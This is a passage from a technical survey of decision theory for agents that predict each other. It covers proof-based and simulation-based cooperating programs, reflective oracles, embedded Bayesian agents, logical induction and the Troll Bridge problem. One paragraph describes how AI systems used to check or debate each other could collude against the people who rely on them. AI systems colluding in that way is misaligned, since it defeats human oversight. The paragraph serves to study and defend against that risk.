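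Another result corrects an example in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The paper says that DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, DIMCID defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "if I cooperate" false and the conditional vacuously true, and proving the conditional makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The same error occurs in proof-based versions of UDT in the 5-and-10 problem, and three experienced researchers overlooked it in a program only a few lines long.

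Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings of the twelve main programs in the study. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. Nobody knows whether a theory needs a proof of about n characters, or a much longer one, to show that no proof of up to n characters reaches a contradiction.

The same question arises for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues studied a bounded version that uses one limit, k, for both of its searches. It cooperates with itself and with FairBotₖ if short enough proofs of failure exist, and otherwise defects against both. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by using the stronger theory PA+1 for its second test, but a stronger theory doesn't help when the obstacle is proof length. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* predicted that all its theorems would hold for bounded programs with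 the right parameters, which might require a much larger limit for the second search. For now, mutual cooperation is better established for bounded FairBots than for bounded PrudentBots.

### Simulation that eventually stops

Caspar Oesterheld found a way to cooperate without proofs. The program in his *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), known as ε-grounded FairBot, works like this:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
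    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise run opponent(GroundedFairBot) and return its answer
```

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. But each run has a chance ε of returning C immediately, so the probability that the chain continues beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.05, the chain lasts 20 runs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains last more than 100. When a run returns C immediately, each run above it copies that answer, so the two programs cooperate with probability 1.

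The price is that the program is slightly exploitable. Suppose an opponent cooperates with it with probability p. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the payoffs used here, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player does. The opponent therefore expects

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below ½, the opponent's payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 2. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot gets only 1.1. Two copies of GroundedFairBot are therefore a program equilibrium, and any program that is likely to cooperate gets nearly the full benefit, whatever its code looks like.

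*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. Löb's theorem suggests that they can. Let E be the statement that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate with a FairBot with a large enough search limit. If FairBot finds a proof of E, it cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. This shows that if E is provable, then E is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that E is provable.

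### How much the programs need to see

All these programs receive their opponents' exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that receive less information. Each of eight programs receives a probability distribution over which of the eight it faces. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which represents its caution. Transparency, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this signal removes. The signal reveals nothing at t = 0 and identifies the opponent at t = 1.

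They then simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. With full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. With less transparency, the outcome changed abruptly at a threshold. At α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when t = 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation when t = 0.48.

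| Caution (α) | Lowest transparency (t) at which full cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

These figures apply when the signals confuse programs that behave similarly. When the signals instead confuse programs that have similar code, the threshold at α = 0.5 is 0.07. The figures also assume that the proofs in the undecided pairings are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation with full transparency, and there was no single threshold in the experiments with partial transparency. Under the original assumption, adding two programs that each single out one opponent for defection reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%.

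A theorem from the same paper helps explain why transparency matters. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. Then pure program equilibria can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. So information about an opponent's code supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the opponent will do.

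Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on cases where cooperation is unwelcome. Some proposals for making AI systems safe have one system check another's work, or have two systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. If the systems cooperate, they are colluding against the people who rely on them. The experiments suggest that designers should limit what such systems can learn about one another. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in large language models, but this is still a guess because their experiments used eight short handwritten programs.

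### Learned policies

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large arrays of numbers instead of readable code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple case in which each player chooses a single number θ. The probability that player 1 cooperates is

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, and γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Player 2's probability has the same form with the numbers exchanged. Each player repeatedly adjusts their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

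Suppose both players start at θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, their own probability of cooperating rises, and player 2's rises by γ times as much. Here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the change increases player 1's expected payoff if 2γ > 1. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above ½ and towards defection when it is below. Todorov and colleagues derive the general formula for any symmetric game with two actions, and their simulations switch from defection to cooperation close to the predicted values.

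In this model, the rules of the game fix γ, so a player cannot become more cooperative without making the other player more cooperative too. The model therefore assumes much of what a theory of cooperation would need to explain. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to the other player. Networks that started with a response above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response did not reliably learn that responding would benefit them.

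Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, avoid the problem of reading neural networks by writing each player's policy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and writes a policy in response. It then revises the policy using a written report of how the policy played the game and how it did on tests for programming errors. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a task in which agents must coordinate their movements on a grid. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) as the first work to use language models as approximate readers of other players' programs.

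A language model can read programs that are far too complicated for a proof search, but it can also misread them. FairBot can't be exploited because it relies on a sound theory, which proves only true statements, and there is no such guarantee for a language model's conclusions. Coordination games are also an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects the other to coordinate has no reason to do anything else.

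### What the designers have to decide

UDT and FDT were supposed to tell an agent what to do, but none of these programs was derived from either theory. FairBot's code does not include payoffs, so it would play the same way even if mutual cooperation were the worst outcome for everyone. Its designers compared the payoffs, saw that cooperation was desirable and wrote a program to achieve it.

To choose FairBot itself, a UDT 1.1 agent could treat the opponent's code as its observation and FairBot as one possible policy. But to prefer FairBot to the alternatives, it would have to know how opponents that read its code would have acted if its policy had been different, and UDT doesn't define this conditional. Program equilibrium avoids the question by having someone outside the game choose the program, so each choice gives the opponent different code to read. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution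 designs* argues that researchers should study how such programs interact whether or not their designers chose them well, which seems right for agents that are already running.

Even with an outside designer, the theory does not select one outcome. Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, since neither player can change the other's move by submitting a different program. Other equilibria are lopsided. Suppose player 1's program defects a quarter of the time and player 2's always cooperates, but each always defects if it faces any other program. Player 1 gets 1 + 2 − 0.75 = 2.25 on average, and player 2 gets 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. Player 2 has no better option, because any other program would face a defector and get at most 1.

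Equal treatment is an obvious way to choose among these outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games have no such obvious choice. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but do not solve that problem. Suppose two programs must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and each accepts a division only if it can prove that the other accepts it too. If both were written to propose $5 each, Löb's theorem ensures that they agree. If one was written to accept nothing less than $7 and the other nothing less than $5, they get nothing, no matter how well each can analyze the other's code. Each designer has a reason to write the tougher demand if they expect the other program to give way.

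With three players, even willingness to compromise may not be enough to reach a stable agreement. Suppose any two of them can decide by majority vote how to divide $90. If two agree to take $45 each, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $30. The player now left out can then offer the third player $45. Whatever two players agree on, the one left out can offer one of them more.

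## 2015–2025: Agents that predict each other without infinite regress

Players in a program game can read each other's code, but agents without that access have to predict one another from behaviour. A Bayesian agent does this by listing the strategies the other might be following, giving each a prior probability, and revising the probabilities as it watches the other act. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If both agents work this way, each agent's list should include the strategy the other follows, which itself depends on the other's list.

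That requirement is hard to meet. Agent 1's best response to its list is usually more complicated than anything on the list, because working it out involves predicting with every entry at once. If agent 2 starts with an equally simple list, that list doesn't include what agent 1 actually does. Adding the missing strategy changes agent 2's beliefs, and its new best response may be missing from agent 1's list. Adding that response to agent 1's list then changes agent 1's best response. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this loop and conclude that a solution has to be a fixed point, a set of strategies that contains the best responses to itself.

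AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same problem. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, by producing estimates that only rise towards the true values. AIXI weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, and plans its actions against the weighted mixture. The mixture is itself one of the hypotheses, but finding the best action against it is a harder computation, and no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. AIXI can learn any computable environment, but it has no guarantee of learning to predict another AIXI.

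### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game, where each player knows their own payoffs and sees every move. They showed that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the others actually do, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

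The probability can be very small. A Bayesian predictor that gives the truth a prior probability of w has a total expected error of at most log₂(1/w) bits, no matter how long the game lasts. If w is 1/1,024, the total is at most 10 bits.

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using a family of strategies gₜ. Each gₜ cooperates until round t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who expects the opponent to use some gₜ only has to decide when to defect first, because both will defect from then on. Whatever the player believes about t, some member of the family is a best response. But the family is tiny, and it excludes strategies that forgive a defection. Economists then proved several results suggesting that no rich family could contain a best response to every belief about which member the opponent uses.

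### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found the main ingredient of a solution. They gave every program access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A program can query it to learn whether some program T returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if T flips coins and queries the same oracle. This avoids the hierarchy that arises with a halting oracle, like the one in proof-based UDT, which answers questions only about programs that don't use it. Questions about its users would require a stronger oracle, and so on.

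The oracle's answer must be yes if T returns 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Some programs never halt, so their probabilities of returning 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The full definition therefore requires a number q for each program T, with

P(T returns 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T returns 0),

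such that the answer is yes for every p below q and no for every p above it. If T always halts, q is simply the probability that T returns 1. If it doesn't, the oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs, and the definition does not fix how.

The obvious way to attack such a device is to ask it for a prediction and then do the opposite:

```
T():
    ask the oracle: "does T() return 1 with probability above 1/2?"
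    if the answer is yes, return 0
    otherwise return 1
```

The oracle can't always give the same answer, because T always returns 0 if the oracle always says yes, making the right answer no, and always returns 1 if it always says no, making the right answer yes. If the oracle instead says yes with probability a, T returns 1 with probability 1 − a. The rules allow a random answer only when this probability is exactly ½, so a = ½ is the only value that works.

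T can still compute nearly everything about its own behaviour. A program that queries the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on, halves the remaining range each time, so ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. No query can confirm that the value is exactly ½, and this limit keeps the oracle consistent. Using the oracle also avoids an infinite regress, because the program making the query never has to simulate the program it is querying about.

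*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the original proof that reflective oracles exist. The proof can be pictured as correcting two infinite tables against each other. One table gives the probability of answering yes to each possible question, and the other gives the probability of each program's possible outputs. In the correction, each answer must fit the listed outputs, and each program's output probabilities must be those that result from running it one step further, with the listed answers used as coin flips. A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if the correction can leave both unchanged.

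Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a pair. It requires, among other things, that any mixture of two permitted corrections is also a permitted correction. Allowing random answers at the threshold satisfies this requirement. For the program T above, the correct answer jumps from no to yes as the probability of returning 1 rises past ½, and at exactly ½ any random mix of the two is allowed. The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find one.

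### Equilibrium from the oracle

Fixed-point theorems are also the usual way to prove that games have Nash equilibria, and reflective oracles turn this connection into a procedure for the players. Suppose each player's program knows the rules of the game and the source code of the other players. To choose between actions a and b, whose expected values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, the program asks the oracle about a second program that returns 1 with probability

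½(V(a) − V(b) + 1).

This is above ½ exactly when a is better. An ordinary program that estimated the two values ever more closely would never finish if they were equal. The oracle always answers, and when the values are equal either action will do.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 2 chooses heads with probability above ½. Player 1's program then always chooses heads, so player 2's program always chooses tails, a contradiction. A probability below ½ also leads to a contradiction, so player 2 must choose heads exactly half the time, and so must player 1. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when it is asked to compare two equal values, not from a rule in either program. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who reason like this are in a Nash equilibrium in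 any game whose chance events a program can simulate, even in situations that the players never reach.

These players know each other's code. To handle players who don't, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed in 2016 that each player's hypotheses should be all the strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy. It also includes a mixture that gives some weight to every member of the class and, because programs can use the oracle to compare actions, a best response to that mixture. The class therefore contains the agents who use it to predict one another, which AIXI's class does not. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, along with a result for games whose rules the players do not know:

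| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What players know | Their own payoffs and every past move | Only their own past actions, observations and rewards |
| How they choose | Best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| What happens, for any margin ε > 0 | Play eventually stays within ε of what some near-equilibrium would produce | The probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

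The second result covers every computable game, including a single endless game that never repeats. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. They explore by Thompson sampling, which means that a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They need to explore because a Bayesian who always takes the best action given its beliefs may never try an action it thinks might be disastrous, and so never find out if that belief was wrong.

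Wyeth and colleagues explain why the older impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy takes only actions that the randomising one takes fairly often. The oracle class contains a strategy that violates this assumption. In round t, it queries the oracle for the t-th program's action and does the opposite, so every deterministic program eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

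Another result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is harder to dismiss. Rational players of matching pennies randomise only if they value heads and tails exactly equally. If someone adds a small random real number to each payoff, exact equality has probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class of games excludes arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the outputs the oracle assigns to programs that never halt affect the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but the equilibrium then depends on a fine adjustment of the players' beliefs that no evidence from the game requires.

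Leike and his co-authors also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on each of the oracle's answer probabilities. The same holds for the strategies in the table's second column. But the program can never provide a bound on the error of its current guess, so a player who has to move after an hour of computing must use a guess that may be far off. The construction shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle and that an idealised agent need not be wholly beyond computation to achieve it, but it does not provide an agent that anyone could run.

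### Who chooses the fixed point

A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts leaves only one consistent answer. A program that does what the oracle predicts leaves three, since the oracle can consistently say yes always, never, or exactly half the time. This freedom matters in games. Take the payoffs from the two-button problem that troubled UDT 1.0, but give the buttons to two separate agents who use the oracle. Each gets $10 if both press green, $5 if both press red, and nothing if they differ. The oracle then has three consistent options:

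| Each agent's probability of pressing green | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 |
| 0 | $5 |
| 1/3 | $3.33 |

In the last row, green is worth 1/3 × $10 and red is worth 2/3 × $5, so the agents are indifferent between them and the oracle may give them these odds. Both agents prefer the first row, but their preferences don't affect which oracle they get. They can know everything about each other's behaviour and still get the worst of the three outcomes.

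The agents must also use the same oracle. If agent 1's oracle predicted that both would press green, and agent 2's that both would press red, each agent would be certain of a false prediction and both would get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared-oracle assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. In both cases, something outside the decision theory has already coordinated the agents.

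The agents reason using CDT, so each computes the value of its actions while holding the other players' strategies fixed. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent therefore defects and correctly predicts that the copy will too. The oracle removes the regress but does not link the agent's choice to the copy's.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, comes slightly closer. It predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it. It keeps one set of beliefs about which policy it is running and another about its environment, then takes the action that leads to the best result if it goes on behaving as predicted. Its self-predictions can become accurate only if its actual policy is among its hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assumed this, and Wyeth and colleagues proved it for the case where the hypotheses are the strategies available to programs with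 a reflective oracle. Self-AIXI treats its latest action as evidence about its own later actions, as EDT does. It does not treat the action as evidence about its environment, so it learns nothing about a copy of itself from its own actions.

### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for what it observes. After a history h, the agent updates on its own action a in the same way as it would on an observation:

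w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Here w(λ | h) is the current weight of universe λ, λ(a | h) is the probability of action a in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of that probability over all universes. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes it has taken that action, updates the weights in this way, and works out what it should then expect.

For example, suppose an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma considers four universes:

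| Universe | Prior | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |

These are the same odds as against the earlier opponent that matched the agent's choice 90% of the time, so the agent again values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2, and cooperates. The agent's uncertainty about which universe it inhabits connects the two moves, although no universe in the table contains a causal link between them. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would put the other's chance of cooperating at ½ whatever it did itself, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

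Meulemans and colleagues measure this link as the log of the ratio between a universe's prior probability and the probability it would have if the agent and its environment were independent. For the universe where both cooperate, this is log₂(0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.85 bits. For a universe where only one does, it is about −2.3 bits. They prove that the average is always positive under a prior like AIXI's, which favours short descriptions. A universe where two agents share a program has a shorter description than one with a separate program for each. On average over the prior, an agent that takes such similarities into account predicts at least as well as one that ignores them.

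They could have defined a CDT version of their agent, which would update on observations but not on its own actions. They chose EDT because it allows cooperation between similar agents, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. They set FDT aside because they considered it hard to formalise in their setting. Choosing EDT leaves their agent open to the standard objections to that theory, including the cosmic-ray case, in which taking a rare action is evidence of something bad that the action did not cause.

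### How similar agents come to cooperate

In a longer example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma but care only about the current round, so neither can influence the other through threats or promises. They don't know that they are identical. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool.

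Let c be the current probability of the copy hypothesis. Cooperating costs an agent 1 whatever the other does, and it adds c to the probability that the other cooperates, which is worth 2c. The agent therefore cooperates once c exceeds ½. After k rounds in which both defect, Bayes' rule gives

c = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where mₖ is the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α = 0.2 and mₖ falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

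| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | Probability of a copy (c) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

The agents make the same move each time, and this alone persuades them that they are alike, even though the moves are defections. Once they start to cooperate, each further matching move strengthens the evidence, and they cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect made up 30% of the pool, c could not rise above 0.45 and the agents would defect forever.

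The result therefore depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any particular pair, but there are many more pairs of different agents than of identical ones, and their weights add up. Permanent defection is also a very simple policy, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it substantial weight. Such a prior guarantees some connection between similar agents, but it doesn't guarantee that the connection is strong enough to make them cooperate.

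### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

These agents also need a grain of truth for their predictions to become accurate, and the truth now includes the agent. This condition is unusually circular because changing the prior changes what the agent does, which changes the universe that the prior has to include. Putting the agent into its own hypotheses is not enough to meet it. Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied Joint AIXI, which predicts actions and observations together but keeps AIXI's original type of hypothesis, and found that the agent's own behaviour still falls outside its hypothesis class.

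Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new sequence predictor, the reflective universal inductor, whose hypotheses include programs that call the inductor itself. This allows a universe to contain several agents that all predict with it. The researchers prove that such a predictor exists, so their agents can in principle reason consistently about other agents that are reasoning about them.

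They also define the outcome that such agents reach, called a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. They prove that play in a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the grain-of-truth condition holds and the agents give every possible history positive probability. If the agents see no connection between their own choices and those of others, they end up near an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

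In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium when each agent believes that if it defected, the other would too. But two agents who are certain to cooperate never test that belief, and the probability that one defects given that the other does is again 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability by treating certainty as the limit of near-certainty. Suppose the agents both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. For any positive ε, this probability is 1, so its limit as ε goes to zero is also 1.

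Taking the same limit differently gives the opposite answer. If the remaining probability ε goes to the case where the agent defects and the other still cooperates, defection seems to be worth 3, and cooperation is no longer the best response. Both versions agree about everything that actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents share a distribution over possible universes that settles what would happen if an agent acted differently. They suggest that this distribution might reflect genetic kinship or a designer's decision to have a system play against itself. This gives "if I did otherwise" a precise meaning, but the meaning comes from the prior or from outside the agent, and the agent cannot work it out from its own code.

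### Still updating

None of these agents is updateless. In the counterfactual mugging, they all refuse to pay once they have seen heads. The embedded agent would not even plan to pay before the toss. When it compares plans, it replaces its predicted actions with the planned ones but keeps the same probabilities for what it will observe after each history. On tails, Omega decides before the agent has done anything, so the agent assigns the $100 the same probability x under every plan. It values planning to pay at 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100x and planning to refuse at 0.5 × $100x, so refusing looks $5 better whatever x is.

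Meulemans and colleagues mention a policy-evidential version of EDT that would treat the whole plan as evidence, but they do not develop it. Without it, their agent could still do better if it could irreversibly commit to paying before the toss. This commitment would be part of the agent's history, so it would raise the probability of the $100, and the agent would make it. Like the CDT agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's predictor arrives, it would stop its own decision procedure from making the later choice.

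## 2016–2021: Agents uncertain about their own reasoning

Dai's updateless agent still lacked a working "mathematical intuition". A proof search gives no probability to a claim it can't settle, and nobody can build a reflective oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but an ordinary computer could calculate the probabilities for each step in finite time.

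Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 follows from the definition of π, so you could find out by calculation alone, without observing the world. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and under the laws of probability a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that wonders what its own program will output is uncertain in the same way.

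### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as its price in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time, for example everything that PA can prove in at most n characters by day n. Traders buy and sell shares at each day's prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is published, the trader risks another 50 cents each day. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader exploits a market if, across all the outcomes that the published theorems still allow, its losses have a limit and its gains do not. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time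 it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The prices must account for the traders, who respond to the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders should then buy at any lower price, because the sentence would be true, and sell at 80 cents or more, because it would be false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trade to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large trader and searches each day for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. The price of such paradoxical sentences approaches 80 cents. A reflective oracle avoids a similar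 contradiction by answering at random.

Several theorems about logical inductors bear on agents that reason about themselves:

- *Patterns before proofs.* Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input only by running the program. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the program returns one of these numbers on input n, even if running it would take far longer.
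- *Consistency.* A logical inductor over PA comes to expect that no search of any particular length will find a contradiction in PA. But its probability for the general sentence "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.
- *Current beliefs.* Its beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate, with an error that shrinks to nothing.
- *Future beliefs.* Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about p now.

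The last result is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that acts only on proofs. It has an exception for paradoxical sentences, where a logical inductor can foresee that its later self will get the answer wrong.

All these guarantees hold only eventually, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which questions to work on.

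### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into a decision theory is to compute each action's expected utility conditional on the agent's program returning that action, then take the action with the highest value. This is EDT with a logical inductor's probabilities. It seems to define the conditional that UDT left undefined, because an agent still uncertain about its own output gives every action a positive probability.

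Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the resulting beliefs can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader makes conditional bets, which pay out only if their condition comes true and otherwise return the stake. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent believes these claims and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because the first bet was accurate and the second is void, so it can make the same bets the next day.

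The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor. The definition rules out false beliefs only when a trader can profit from correcting them, and nobody can profit from a bet that is always void. One commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that the agent might take either bill. This does not help, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

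In this example, the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so a logical inductor that respected everything already proved would make the right choice. But researchers wanted logical induction for problems in which such proofs are too long to find, and the difficulty remains for those problems. It is less clear how often it would arise in practice. Garrabrant's trader is a worst case, and according to the discussion below the post, nobody knows how to analyse a logical inductor's behaviour precisely enough to say whether an ordinary one would make this mistake.

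The usual fix is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. The rich trader's bets on the $10 are then sometimes settled, and it loses them. With this change, the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days. But an agent that makes many decisions will explore many times, so if one of its options is disastrous, such as pressing a button that destroys the world, it will eventually take it.

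Exploration also gives misleading evidence about actions that other agents predict. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to it taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, and neither knows in advance when the agent will explore. If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105 a day. On the rare days when it explores and takes the $10, the predictor still expected it to take the $5, so the agent gets about $110. It concludes that the $10 is better and switches. The predictor then comes to expect the $10, and the agent ends up with little more than $10 a day.

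The agent's estimates are correct for random actions, but a deliberate policy of taking the $10 also changes the prediction, which a random action does not. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful agent that tries to imitate it. The imitator can't predict its random defections, so they look profitable.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the remedies for such mistakes cause a different one. Demski set it out in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for agents that act on proofs, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

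```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent, return -10
        otherwise return 10
    otherwise return 0
```

This has the same structure as the program that refuted Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs, with new payoffs and a story. Let the agent A be modal UDT, which searches from the best outcome down, and suppose it considers crossing before staying. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

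1. Assume □B, and assume that the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, PA has also proved that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
3. Either of these contradicts B unless the agent stays, so PA proves that the agent stays.
4. It follows vacuously in PA that crossing yields 10. The agent looks for this proof first and crosses when it finds it. PA can verify all of this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
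5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So □B → B. This reasoning used only the code of A and U, so PA can reproduce it, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

The agent finds the proof of B and stays. (The write-up assumes that the agent crosses before it assumes □B, and then applies Löb's theorem inside that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not a valid step in general. Assuming □B first, as here, avoids the problem.)

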